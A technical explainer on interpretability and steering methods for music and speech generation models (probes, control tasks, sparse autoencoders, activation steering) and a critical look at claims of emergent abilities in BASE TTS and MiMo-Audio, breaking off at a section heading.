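A probe is a small classifier that predicts an attribute from a network's activations. To look for rising loudness, researchers might collect 2,000 clips in which a voice gets either louder or quieter, and label each one. They run the clips through the network, whose weights stay frozen, and save the activations of one layer. Averaging these over time gives one list of numbers, h, for each clip. They then fit the probe on 1,500 of the clips:

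p(rising | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, b, and converts the sum into a probability. With just two activations, 1.2 and 0.4, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Fitting changes only the weights and b. The researchers then test the probe on the other 500 clips, ideally from new speakers, and repeat the procedure for every layer.

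Only the probe is trained on these labels, so the network's developers need not have labelled anything. The averaging makes the task harder, because a voice that climbs steadily from 60 to 70 decibels has the same average level as one that falls steadily from 70 to 60. The probe can use loudness to tell them apart only if the activations at each moment already depend on the earlier sound.

### Why a high score is not enough

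Even if the probe classifies 85% of the new clips correctly, it may have learned to recognise the sentences rather than the change in loudness. This could happen if the clips contain only 40 different sentences and people tend to get louder in "Get out of here!" and quieter in "Sleep well".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for text models that would work here too. A coin toss decides for each sentence whether all its clips count as "rising" or "falling", however they sound. A new probe trained on these false labels can beat 50% only by recognising a sentence and remembering its label. If it reaches 60%, then

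selectivity = 85% − 60% = 25 points

and only this gap counts as evidence about the network.

The false labels must be tied to something that recurs, such as a sentence or a speaker. If each clip were given its own random label, the probe could learn nothing that applied to new clips. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied networks trained on formal puzzles, shuffled the labels across whole sequences. Its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task.

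Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a text model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the false ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. The bigger probe could have learned nearly any assignment of labels to words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

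Selectivity is only a rough guide, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that false labels create a different kind of task. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that probes were substantially less accurate on false labels when given activations from a random network instead of a trained one, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. In the loudness example, a network that represented sentences very clearly would have a higher control score and a smaller gap, even if it represented loudness just as well.

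A single round of coin tosses can also give an unusually high or low control score by chance, so *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with the spread of the control scores as well as their average. A gap of 25 points is convincing if repeated controls score between 58% and 62%, but much less so if they range from 45% to 80%.

Another useful comparison is with an untrained network that has the same design but random weights. It still mixes and passes on the incoming sound, so a probe may be able to recover a lot from it. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, tested two speech recognisers and a model that matches spoken captions with pictures. None of the three generates sound. For one of them, a probe that looked at single moments identified speech sounds only slightly better from the trained network than from the random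 one. Averaging over the whole utterance made the difference clear.

### Key, tempo and chords in Jukebox and MusicGen

Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator with 5 billion parameters, learned to predict the audio codes of 1.2 million songs. Its developers labelled each song with its artist and genre but not its key. In an early study, *Codified audio language modeling learns useful representations for music information retrieval*, Castellon, Donahue and Liang (2021) trained probes to name the key of electronic dance tracks, with partial credit for near misses. Probes on Jukebox's activations scored 66.7 out of 100. Probes on two networks trained to predict tags such as "jazz" or "happy" scored about 13, while answering "F minor" every time would score 15.

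This supports the idea that predicting audio teaches attributes that labels leave out. But a third network, CLMR, also learned without tags and scored only 14.9, so avoiding labels isn't sufficient. Castellon and colleagues suspect CLMR scored low because it was trained on transposed copies of the music, which would teach a network to ignore key. The networks also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prediction.

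A simple calculation of how much energy falls on each of the twelve notes, with no trained network, scored 56.5. Jukebox's advantage over this baseline is much smaller than over the tagging networks. Jukebox did better on mood, where its activations explained 61.7% of the variation in how positive listeners found a piece, compared with 46.6% for the best tagging network and 26.5% for the best hand-designed measurement.

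Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that defined emergent abilities in 2022, ran a cleaner test in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* They synthesised clips that varied one musical property at a time. The tonal clips used 92 instruments, so a probe couldn't rely on the sound of any one instrument. For tempo, they trained the probe on the middle of the range and tested it on faster and slower clips. The table gives the share of variation explained for tempo and accuracy for the other properties, both with a maximum of 1.

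| What the probe received | Notes | Scales | Chord progressions | Tempo | Average of all seven properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox | 0.951 | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| MusicGen-Small | 0.897 | 0.949 | 0.942 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| MusicGen-Large | 0.866 | 0.905 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| MusicGen's codec | 0.729 | 0.383 | 0.330 | 0.947 | 0.701 |
| Hand-designed measurements | 0.941 | 0.972 | 0.868 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

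The last row matters most because standard measurements of the sound's spectrum did about as well as MusicGen-Large, so a score of 0.929 doesn't prove that the model has learned any music theory. The probe may have used information present in any good description of the sound. Chord progressions are slightly better evidence, since MusicGen-Large beat the hand-designed measurements on them. It also did far better than its own codec, although the probe received only 128 numbers per clip from the codec, compared with 2,048 from the main network.

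The probes for the main networks had a hidden layer of 512 units. Zhao, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Autoregressive Music Generation with Recursive Feature Machines*, report that a linear probe identified scales with 15.8% accuracy, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing. For tempo, the linear probe did as well as the larger one. MusicGen's activations therefore seem to contain tempo in a directly readable form, whereas identifying a scale depended largely on the larger probe's own computation.

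### Reading an attribute does not show that the model uses it

Even a perfect probe with perfect controls shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe may detect the hum of a refrigerator in a recording even though the hum doesn't affect the words the network generates next.

To find out whether the network uses an attribute, researchers can remove the direction that the probe reads:

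h ← h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) × w

After this step w · h is always zero, so the original probe can no longer detect the attribute. A change in the output shows that the direction mattered, but if the output stays the same, the network may still be using a second copy of the information in another direction. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* argues that removing one direction can't show whether a network needs an attribute. Training a new probe after the removal would show whether such a copy exists.

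### Neurons that respond to one kind of sound

A probe, like a planned test of a model's output, can find only the attributes that researchers thought to look for. Researchers can instead examine the network's units to see what each one responds to.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, did this with M2D, a network that analyses sound and can't generate it. M2D learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of recordings. For each of its 36,864 neurons, they counted the share of clips in each class that activated it, P꜀, divided these shares by their sum to get p꜀, and calculated the entropy:

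H = −Σ p꜀ log p꜀

A low entropy means the neuron responds to few classes. Suppose there are four classes and a neuron is active in 90% of the laughter clips and 2% of the clips in each other class. Its entropy is 0.30, compared with 1.39 for a neuron that responds equally to all four.

Across eight collections of speech, music and other sounds, M2D had selective neurons for virtually every class, with an average of 102 per class. A network with the same design but trained on labelled sounds had them for 87% of the classes, with an average of 55 per class. The difference was largest for speakers grouped by gender and nationality, where the network trained on labelled sounds had selective neurons for only 49% of the classes.

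Some of these neurons probably look selective by chance, because the method always picks the neurons with the lowest entropy and the collection of speakers had only 1,500 clips spread over 35 countries. Agreement between collections is more convincing because chance results are unlikely to repeat. Many of the M2D neurons that responded to female speakers in one collection also did so in another, and the same was true for male speakers. This hardly happened in the labelled network.

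Classes that share neurons are often similar in sound rather than meaning. "Cough" shared more neurons with "dog" than with the coughing class in another collection. Anger shared many neurons with happiness, presumably because both make a voice more energetic.

When Kawamura and colleagues switched off 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness, a classifier built on M2D became worse at recognising those two emotions. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. However, switching off 26 neurons shared by classical music and jazz made the classifier better at recognising country and pop. The selected neurons influence the classifier's decisions, but their effect isn't always limited to the classes used to identify them. These results don't show whether a model that generates speech has similar neurons.

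### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* looks instead for combinations of activations that recur. It rewrites the activations at each moment as a sum of a few features from a long list, for example 3.1 × "harpsichord" + 1.4 × "fast notes" + 0.6 × "echo". Nobody supplies the list. A second, small network learns it by compressing and rebuilding the activations x:

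z = the k largest values of ReLU(W₁x + b₁), with all others set to zero

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training lowers the error ‖x − x̂‖², and each column of W₂ becomes one feature. After training, someone names each feature by listening to the clips that activate it most strongly.

Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, applied this method to MusicGen with about 160,000 music clips. The largest setting had 65,536 features, of which at most 100 could be active at once. They kept features that responded to between 1% and 25% of the test clips. Across all layers and settings, 4,697 features remained, 4,527 from MusicGen-Large and 170 from MusicGen-Small. The number of distinct concepts is lower because different autoencoders sometimes learned the same one. For example, three learned distorted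 rock guitar in the same layer.

Some features match familiar categories such as taiko drums, Baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. These attributes may have been labelled, since MusicGen learned from music paired with text, which often mentions genres and instruments. Other features are harder to put into words, such as one that responds to a single instrument holding a single note and another that responds to wavering, bell-like sounds. Captions rarely describe such things, so the model is more likely to have learned these features from the audio alone.

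The names given to the features are less certain than the features themselves. Singh and colleagues used standard audio classifiers to name features, and also had Gemini name each one from the ten clips that activated it most strongly. Listeners who picked the best name for a feature rated their confidence at 3.96 out of 5 for the classifiers' suggestions but only 3.19 for Gemini's, which recognises sounds less reliably despite its wider vocabulary.

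In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the compressed sound inside three codecs and linked the resulting features to pitch, timbre and loudness. They used these links to track how the three properties take shape while DiffRhythm, a text-to-music model, generates a piece. This can show when loudness settles during generation, but it reveals less about what DiffRhythm's main network has learned, because the features describe the codec's representation.

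### Steering as a causal test

LAION used steering when it tried and failed to make a voice more emotional. In steering, researchers add a direction to the model's activations while it generates. If the prompt and random seed stay the same, any change in the sound comes from the added direction. If the change matches the attribute, the direction affects how the model produces that attribute. Researchers should also test a random direction of equal size, as LAION did, because almost any large change to the activations alters the output.

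Singh and colleagues steered MusicGen-Large in 1,071 tests of features from six autoencoders, always using the prompt "Simple melody". In about a quarter of the tests, the output became more similar to the feature's example clips, as measured by CLAP. This is weak evidence on its own, because steering in an irrelevant direction would also move some outputs closer to the clips by chance.

Their listening test is stronger evidence. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips, and in each set they chose which of three versions best matched an example of the feature. They picked the steered version 66 times out of 100, and the unsteered and randomly steered versions 17 times each. The sets came from the 50 features that responded best to steering, so the result is evidence that some features control the sound, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

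Zhao and colleagues took their directions from probes instead. For each clip, they calculated the gradient g, which gives the change in activations that would alter the probe's answer fastest. They combined the gradients of n clips into a matrix

M = (1/n) × Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

and used the direction to which the probe was most sensitive, the top eigenvector of M. Pushing all 48 layers of MusicGen-Large equally harmed the sound, so they favoured the layers with the best probes and applied the push at a random 30% of the steps.

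The following table compares how well their probes read six attributes from labelled clips with how often steering produced the requested one.

| Attribute | Reading accuracy | Guessing | Output correct, weakest push | Output correct, strongest push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 85.0% | 8.3% | 23.1% | 82.4% |
| Interval | 97.5% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 22.3% |
| Chord type | 98.4% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 34.4% |
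| Scale | 95.6% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Chord progression | 94.3% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
| Time signature | 90.0% | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.5% |

As with LAION's emotion ratings, how accurately an attribute could be read from the network poorly predicted how well it could be steered. Notes were the hardest to read but by far the easiest to steer, while scales were easy to read but could be steered only slightly better than chance.

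Part of the failure may come from the scoring, because probes trained on simple synthetic clips also judged the generated music. For notes, Zhao and colleagues checked the result by measuring which note had the most energy in the audio. This was the requested note in 18.5% of clips with the weakest steering and 66.5% with the strongest. Naming the note in the text prompt gave 36.0% without steering and 85.1% with the strongest steering. MusicGen can evidently produce a particular note more reliably than it does from a text prompt alone. Steering in an irrelevant direction would be very unlikely to favour the right note out of twelve.

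Other work supports steering in music rather than speech. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) steered the music generator Ace-Step towards two or three concepts at once, such as a female voice, a piano and a slower tempo. Steering only selected parts of the network gave the best result in 15 of 18 comparisons, though these covered only nine combinations of concepts, each scored by two models.

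*Latent Space Disentanglement via Activation Steering for Interpretable Attribute Control* (2026) studied a model that generates notes rather than sound. Average pitch rose by about 13 semitones for each unit of steering strength, and a linear fit explained 82% of the variation. The published significance level is consistent with a calculation from nine averages, so individual pieces probably varied more. The strongest upward steering raised the pitch by 15.5 semitones, while equally strong downward steering lowered it by 29.

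### Changing the push over time

Zhao and colleagues replaced the fixed steering strength with one that changes over time, so that a note could fade in, fade out or come and go in waves. They also faded from one note to another. Over 1,500 steps, or 30 seconds, they reduced the steering strength for the first note from 0.45 to zero while raising it for the second from zero to 0.45. Averaged over 500 pairs of notes, the probe's estimates changed as intended, with the first note becoming less likely and the second more likely. The music's match with its text prompt was 0.25, down from 0.33 without steering.

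These estimates came from a probe inside MusicGen, and the probe may have picked up part of the push itself. Measuring the energy of both notes in the finished sound, second by second, would rule this out.

A planned schedule can't correct itself if the model responds too weakly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) measures the attribute during generation and adjusts the push according to the error e, the difference between the target and the current value:

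push = A × e + B × (sum of past errors) + C × (latest change in e)

The first term alone usually stops short of the target, because the push shrinks as the error does. The second term keeps growing until the error disappears, and the third dampens sudden swings. Compared with a constant push, this method needed 62–67% less intervention and damaged the music slightly less. The model in this experiment also generated notes rather than sound. With an audio model, the controller would need a reliable running estimate of the attribute, which is easy to get for loudness but difficult for mood.

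### Steering models that listen

Audio-language models such as Audio Flamingo 3 receive sound and answer in text. In *Nudging Hidden States*, Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered four such models to make them reason step by step about spoken maths and science problems. They ran the same questions with and without an instruction to reason, averaged the difference between the resulting activations, and pushed the models' activations in that direction. After each push, they rescaled the activations to their original length to keep the model stable.

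Steering with directions calculated only from written questions raised accuracy on spoken ones by 2.5 points on average and by 4.4 points for Audio Flamingo 3. The models apparently represent part of this behaviour the same way for text and speech. Ieong and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used steering to improve the recognition of sound attributes, but their own experiments test reasoning, so they don't show that a direction learned from the written word "whisper" would help a model recognise a whisper or make a speech generator produce one.

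### How to look for vocal effort in a speech model

The same methods could test whether a model that can generate a raised voice represents vocal effort internally. Researchers would record people reading the same sentences in a normal and a raised voice, then set all the recordings to the same average level so that a probe would have to rely on other signs of effort, such as higher pitch and stronger high frequencies. If the model represents vocal effort, the probe should do better on new speakers and sentences than a probe given only those two measurements or one attached to an untrained copy of the network.

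Next, the researchers would shift the model's activations along the probe's direction, with a strength that rises from zero over four seconds, and measure the loudness curve, the pitch and the balance of frequencies. If only the loudness rises, the direction controls volume. If the pitch and the high frequencies rise too, and a shift in a random direction has no such effect, the direction controls something much closer to effort.

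Researchers could then remove the direction while a user asks the model to speak up. If the model still answers sensibly but no longer gets louder, it was using this direction to comply. If it still gets louder, they should use a new probe to look for a second copy before concluding that the direction was irrelevant.

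## Whether speech abilities appear suddenly as training grows

A probe or listening test usually examines one finished model. To find out whether an ability appears suddenly, researchers have to compare models of increasing size, as Amazon did with BASE TTS in 2024, or test one model repeatedly while it trains, as Xiaomi did with MiMo-Audio in 2025. Both companies report a sudden gain and liken it to the jumps reported earlier for large text models.

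### BASE TTS: three models and 140 sentences

Amazon trained three versions of the network that predicts speech codes from text.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training audio | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| Parameters | 150 million | 400 million | 980 million |
| Layers | 16 | 30 | 32 |
| Width (activations per layer) | 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 |

Łajszczak and colleagues give the medium model 400 million parameters in their table and conclusion, but 500 million in the abstract and the discussion of results. A network of this kind has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, plus some for its vocabulary. For the medium model, this is 12 × 30 × 1,024² = 377 million, so 400 million is the better figure. The 500 million may include the separate network that turns codes into sound, which has about 150 million.

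The team expected larger versions of the model to start reading difficult sentences properly without specific training. They wrote 20 English sentences for each of seven categories, and a linguist scored the readings from 1 to 3.

| Category | Example | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns | "Jake Park boasts a beautiful hand-built wooden bird feeder." | Doesn't recognise the compound | Natural stress |
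| Emotions | "We did it! We won the championship!" | No audible emotion | Right emotion, well rendered |
| Foreign words | "Perestroika and Glasnost Define a New Era" | Wrongly anglicised | Correct in the original language, or an accepted English form |
| Paralinguistics | "psst. psst. look right here." | Ignores words such as "shhh" and "phew" | Natural, for example with a voiceless "shhh" |
| Punctuation | "Emergency @ home; call ASAP!" | Glitches at unusual symbols | Right pauses, and "at" for "@" |
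| Questions | "You're a copper?" | Wrong intonation | Correct intonation |
| Syntax | "The complex houses married and single soldiers and their families." | Misreads the structure | Correct and natural |

"You're a copper?" has the word order of a statement, so the question mark is the only sign that the pitch should rise. In the sentence about the soldiers, "houses" is a verb, and a reader who takes it for a noun will probably put the stress and the pause in the wrong places.

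### A large gain, then a small one

The small model averaged less than 1.25 for emotions, paralinguistics and foreign words, so more than three quarters of its readings in these categories must have received the lowest possible score, 1. It scored below 1.75 in every category. The medium model scored at least 1.75 in all of them and came close to the maximum for compound nouns. The large model scored slightly higher still, except on compound nouns, where there was almost no room to improve.

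Emotions and paralinguistics remained the hardest categories, and even the large model averaged around 2.0 in them. In both, the score rose by more than 0.5 from small to medium and by no more than about 0.25 from medium to large. Łajszczak and colleagues interpret the 2.0 as showing that the model detects words like "whispered" but doesn't convincingly produce the speech they describe. The average alone can't confirm this, because a model that fails completely on half the sentences and reads the other half perfectly would also score 2.0.

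Native speakers also rated the naturalness of these sentences from 0 to 100. A male voice scored 61.5 with the small model, 70.5 with the medium one and 72.2 with the large one. A female voice scored 68.1, 72.0 and 72.3. Again, most of the gain came between the small and medium models, and the gain from medium to large was statistically significant only for the male voice.

However, the small model comes much closer to the large one in these ratings than in the linguist's scores. With the female voice, its rating was already 94% of the large model's. Listeners can evidently find a voice fairly natural in sentences where a linguist hears no emotion. The listening test also had no fixed reference points, such as a real recording at the top of the scale, so a rating of 68 is meaningful only relative to the other versions' ratings.

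### What three models can't show

From the small to the medium model, the training audio grew tenfold and the number of parameters 2.7-fold. From medium to large, the factors were 10 and 2.5. The two steps were about equally big, so uneven spacing doesn't explain why the first brought a much larger gain. Because size and data grew together, the experiment can't separate their effects. To do that, Amazon would also have needed to train a 400-million-parameter model on 1,000 hours and a 150-million-parameter model on 10,000 hours.

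The small model may well have failed because it had too little data. If one hour in 2,000 is whispered, the small model's training data included half an hour of whispering, the medium model's five hours and the large model's fifty. The models also learned language only from their transcripts, and at 150 words per minute, the small model's 1,000 hours of speech contain about 9 million words. "Bellowed" and "whimpered" may have appeared too rarely for it to learn how people say the lines that go with them. A bigger network trained on the same data might have failed too.

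The amount of data needed to learn an attribute also depends on the kind of recordings. Meta's dGSLM learned to generate laughter from 2,000 hours of telephone calls, although it didn't have to predict from text when laughter should occur. So 10,000 hours can't be a general minimum for such sounds.

Three models are also too few to locate a threshold. Łajszczak and colleagues say that emergent abilities start to occur between about 1,000 and 10,000 hours of data, and between 100 million and 500 million parameters, but those ranges are just the gap between their first two models. A sudden jump at 3,000 hours would produce the same three scores as a steady improvement across the whole gap. Testing four or five more models within the gap would distinguish the two.

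The comparison with text models is also loose. The paper cites tasks on which text models improved sharply between 10²² and 10²⁴ training operations. BASE TTS uses about 30 speech tokens per second, so 10,000 hours of speech is about 1.1 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is 6 operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data took the medium model about 6 × 400 million × 1.1 billion = 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Even ten passes would come to only about 0.3% of 10²², the low end of the range for text models.

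The sound-producing network receives the main network's internal activations instead of just its codes, so it works only with the version it was built for. Some of the small model's poor readings may therefore be caused by faults in this second network. The expert scores also come from a single linguist, and the paper doesn't report whether the linguist knew which model produced each reading.

### MiMo-Audio's jump at 0.7 trillion tokens

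Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio*, published in September 2025, follows a single model with 7 billion parameters through its training. It tests the model with few-shot prompting, in which the model receives several worked examples but its weights don't change. *MiMo-Audio* reports that performance on four tests was negligible until the model had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose sharply, kept improving more slowly and eventually levelled off. The paper calls this a "phase transition" and a "GPT-3 moment" for speech, after the OpenAI text model that made few-shot prompting famous in 2020.

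In the figure of "0.7 trillion tokens", Xiaomi counts each patch of four audio frames, or 0.16 seconds of sound, as one audio token. The model's codec produces 25 frames per second with 8 codes each. A small network, the patch encoder, condenses each patch into one vector, so the language model processes only 6.25 vectors per second. Another network, the patch decoder, turns the language model's output back into the 32 codes of a patch.

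Training had two stages.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 1.2 trillion | 2.6 trillion |
| Audio tokens | 1.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| Parts trained | Patch encoder, language model | Patch encoder, language model, patch decoder |
| What the model learned to predict | Text | Text and audio |

The 2.4 trillion audio tokens of stage 2 amount to 107 million hours, which matches Xiaomi's headline figure of more than 100 million.

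The report doesn't say when the count of 0.7 trillion begins, but it must begin with stage 2. All four tests require spoken output, which the model couldn't produce during stage 1 because that stage didn't train the patch decoder. If the count began with stage 1, the jump would fall in the middle of that stage. Before stage 2, the language model had already trained on the 2.6 trillion tokens of stage 1, and before that on the text that Xiaomi used for the original language model.

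It's also unclear which tokens Xiaomi counts. The labels on the horizontal axis of *MiMo-Audio*'s chart end at 2.0 trillion, but stage 2 has 5 trillion tokens. The axis may show only audio tokens, in which case the jump came after 31 million hours of audio. Or the chart may cover only the first part of the stage, which would put the jump at about 15 million hours, assuming an even mix of text and audio throughout.

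### How Xiaomi scored the four tests

| Test | Worked examples | Score | Labels on the chart's vertical axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking the answer to a written question | 5 | Accuracy | 0–80% |
| Speaking the answer to a spoken question | 5 | Accuracy | 0–70% |
| Voice conversion | 16 | Similarity | 5–40% |
| Speech translation, English to Chinese | 16 | COMET | 45–75 |

The first two tests use SpeechMMLU, a set of 8,549 multiple-choice questions from 34 subjects. Xiaomi used a commercial system to read the questions aloud. Each question has four options, so a model that doesn't know the answers should still get about 25% by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the early model didn't give recognisable answers.

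Another model in the same report shows how large this difference can be. The base version of Kimi-Audio scored 67.9% with spoken questions and written answers, but 0.0% with written questions and spoken answers. It could clearly answer many of the questions in text but couldn't give those answers as speech.

For voice conversion, Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio-Eval Toolkit* uses a WavLM network, presumably to compare the output with the target speaker's voice. This comparison doesn't check whether the model said the right words. All 16 examples contain the target voice, so a model could score highly by repeating the last one. Google's AudioLM had already learned to keep using a voice from its prompt in 2022. To show that MiMo-Audio converts voices, Xiaomi would also have to transcribe the output and compare it with the words of the new clip.

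The final similarity also seems modest. Speech rebuilt by Xiaomi's codec reached 85% similarity to the original recordings in English, while the axis of the voice conversion plot has no label above 40%. The two figures are comparable only if both tests used the same WavLM network. Copying a voice onto new words is also certainly harder than rebuilding a recording.

COMET is a network that rates translations, usually by comparing them with the original sentence and a human translation. The axis labels start at 45, so the early scores were apparently well above zero. The early translations may still have been useless, because COMET doesn't reliably give useless translations a zero. But the report's description of a rise from a "near-zero baseline" fits the accuracy tests better than the translation test.

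Xiaomi also tried few-shot prompts for changing the emotion or speed of a voice and for removing noise. It considered these tasks harder to score automatically and published only demonstrations. The report therefore has no growth curves for the tasks closest to vocal dynamics and doesn't show whether these abilities appeared suddenly. Speed, at least, would have been easy to measure, because software can count syllables per second.

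### Were the tasks new to the model?

*MiMo-Audio* claims that tasks such as voice conversion and style transfer were absent from the training data. This is plausible for exercises that pair one recording with a converted version, since none appear among the seven kinds of training in stage 2: speech continuation, alternating speech and text, transcription, text-to-speech, captioning, text-to-speech with written instructions, and plain text. But several of these teach parts of the supposedly new tasks.

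To change a voice from calm to angry, for example, a model can combine two skills it learned in training. Xiaomi used its machine-written captions of timbre and emotion for training as well as for filtering. Captioning teaches a model to identify anger in a voice, and text-to-speech with instructions teaches it to produce an angry voice from a written description. The model still has to infer the task from 16 pairs of clips and keep the speaker and the words the same.

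Captions help less with voice conversion, because a description like "deep male voice" fits millions of people. But speech continuation trains a model to reproduce the exact voice in its context. For speech translation, the model can recognise the English sentence, translate it into Chinese text and speak the result. Its training included transcription and text-to-speech, and a language model trained on trillions of tokens of text has almost certainly learned to translate. In stage 2, Xiaomi also trained it to write words down while saying them, by alternating between five text tokens and five audio patches.

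The raw audio may also contain examples of the tasks. A language-learning podcast that gives a sentence in English and then in Chinese has the same form as Xiaomi's translation prompt, and comedians often repeat a politician's sentence in that politician's voice. The training data included podcasts, and the report does not describe any search for such material.

MiMo-Audio is weak evidence that a model can learn emotion or timbre without labels, because machine-written captions named both. It may well have combined familiar skills in a new way, which would still be an achievement. A better test of learning without labels would use an attribute that captions rarely mention. For example, researchers could record someone saying 16 sentences both normally and with a pinched nose, give the model the paired recordings, and ask it to convert a new sentence. They would still have to search the captions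 for words such as "nasal" to check that the attribute had not been labelled.

### Did the model learn the tasks, or did it learn to speak?

The patch decoder began training only in stage 2. Until the decoder could produce intelligible speech, the model would fail every test that required a spoken answer, however capable the language model was. This would explain why the accuracy scores started below chance and why such different tests improved at about the same time. Xiaomi attributes the timing to a shared underlying speech competence, and a working decoder would fit that description.

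The amount of training is evidence against this explanation. The jump came after at least 15 million hours of audio, while the medium BASE TTS model produced quite natural speech after 10,000 hours. It would be surprising if the decoder needed more than a thousand times as much audio just to become intelligible. The comparison is imperfect because MiMo-Audio's decoder has to produce 32 codes per patch, and some of the audio in stage 2 served only to teach transcription and captioning. Still, the decoder could probably produce intelligible speech long before 0.7 trillion tokens.

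The language model may have been the bottleneck instead. In stage 1, it learned to respond to sound only with text. In stage 2, it had to learn to control a decoder, and the few-shot tests also required it to recognise a pattern in earlier clips and pass the right instructions to the decoder. An ordinary text-to-speech request is much simpler, so the model might have been able to read a sentence aloud long before it could continue a series of 16 examples. Xiaomi's learning rate warm-up is an unlikely cause, because it lasted for only the first 1% of the stage, or about 50 billion tokens.

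Xiaomi could distinguish these explanations by testing saved versions of the model from different points in training. Each version would read ordinary sentences aloud, with a speech recogniser counting the errors, and answer the SpeechMMLU questions in writing. If the reading errors fall sharply at 0.7 trillion tokens while the written answers have been good all along, the model mainly learned to speak. If it could already read clearly at 0.1 trillion tokens, the later jump has more to do with learning from examples. A few-shot task with spoken examples and written answers would also help, because it doesn't involve the decoder.

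### Growth across models and growth within one run

Amazon's curve plots finished models that differ in size and data, while Xiaomi's plots one model, MiMo-Audio, at successive points in its training. Because the size of MiMo-Audio never changes, its curve can't show emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it.

The two kinds of curve can also give conflicting impressions. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters learns voice conversion after 0.7 trillion tokens, and one with 1 billion learns it after 3 trillion. If a company trains both on 2 trillion tokens, only the larger model can convert voices, so the ability seems to depend on size. If the company continues training the smaller model to 3 trillion, it learns voice conversion too.

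Testing checkpoints from a single training run takes little compute, so researchers can test many of them and tell fairly precisely when a change happens. But a single run may be unusual, and with a different random seed the change might come earlier, later or more gradually. The learning rate also changes during training, so an early checkpoint isn't equivalent to a finished model that trained on less data.

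*From Copying to Composition* (2026), a study of text models, shows how to date such changes more carefully than Xiaomi did. It tracked a few-shot task in which a model had to copy a stem and add two features to it. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and calculated when the curve crossed a fixed threshold, with an interval based on 300 random resamplings of the test items. OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, copied the stem reliably after 11 billion tokens. The model reached 70% accuracy on the first feature after 76 billion tokens and on the second after 338 billion (interval 254 to 480 billion).

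The model needed far more training to handle combinations missing from its examples. Given four choices, it did better than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens. When it had to write the answer itself, it scored 15% after about 3.6 trillion. Learning from examples, which looks like one ability, thus developed over a more than 300-fold increase in training data, and part of the delay depended on the scoring method. The larger version, with 13 billion parameters, learned both features from less data, the first after 34 billion tokens and the second after 245 billion. Speech researchers could apply the same method to voice conversion by separately tracking whether the model keeps the words and whether it adopts the new voice.

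Some abrupt changes during training may well be real. Few-shot learning in text models relies partly on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and predict that it will continue the same way. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had seen induction heads form abruptly, and studies how a simpler copying mechanism appears in a small network. The network used attention, which lets it look back at earlier tokens. With standard attention, the loss dropped suddenly once the training set reached about 300 examples, whereas it fell continuously with a simplified linear form. A network's loss can therefore improve suddenly, as well as its test scores.

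It is less clear that this happened in MiMo-Audio. Xiaomi started from a text model that had presumably formed induction heads already, so the model would have had to extend an existing ability to audio. Researchers could look for such heads at the checkpoints before and after 0.7 trillion tokens. Switching them off should then harm voice conversion much more than ordinary text-to-speech.

*Latent Speech-Text Transformer* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of size by comparing models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each trained on about 100 billion tokens. On a spoken version of HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations, the standard design scored 36.8% at the smaller size and 42.0% at the larger one. The paper's own design scored 41.3% and 44.2%, so switching to it helped the small model almost as much as increasing the number of parameters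 sevenfold. Neither design went from chance to success between the two sizes, although a jump could have occurred below 1 billion parameters. The larger models also trained with bigger batches and fewer updates, so size wasn't the only difference.

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (Cuervo and Marxer, 2024) likewise found that a speech model's grasp of grammar and meaning improves predictably as its loss falls. Both papers test what a model says, so an ability like whispering on cue could still develop differently.

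## How the choice of score can create or hide a jump

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about how many of the jumps reported for large text models were real. Critics think the models often improved steadily and the scoring made the improvement look sudden.

### The jumps reported for text models

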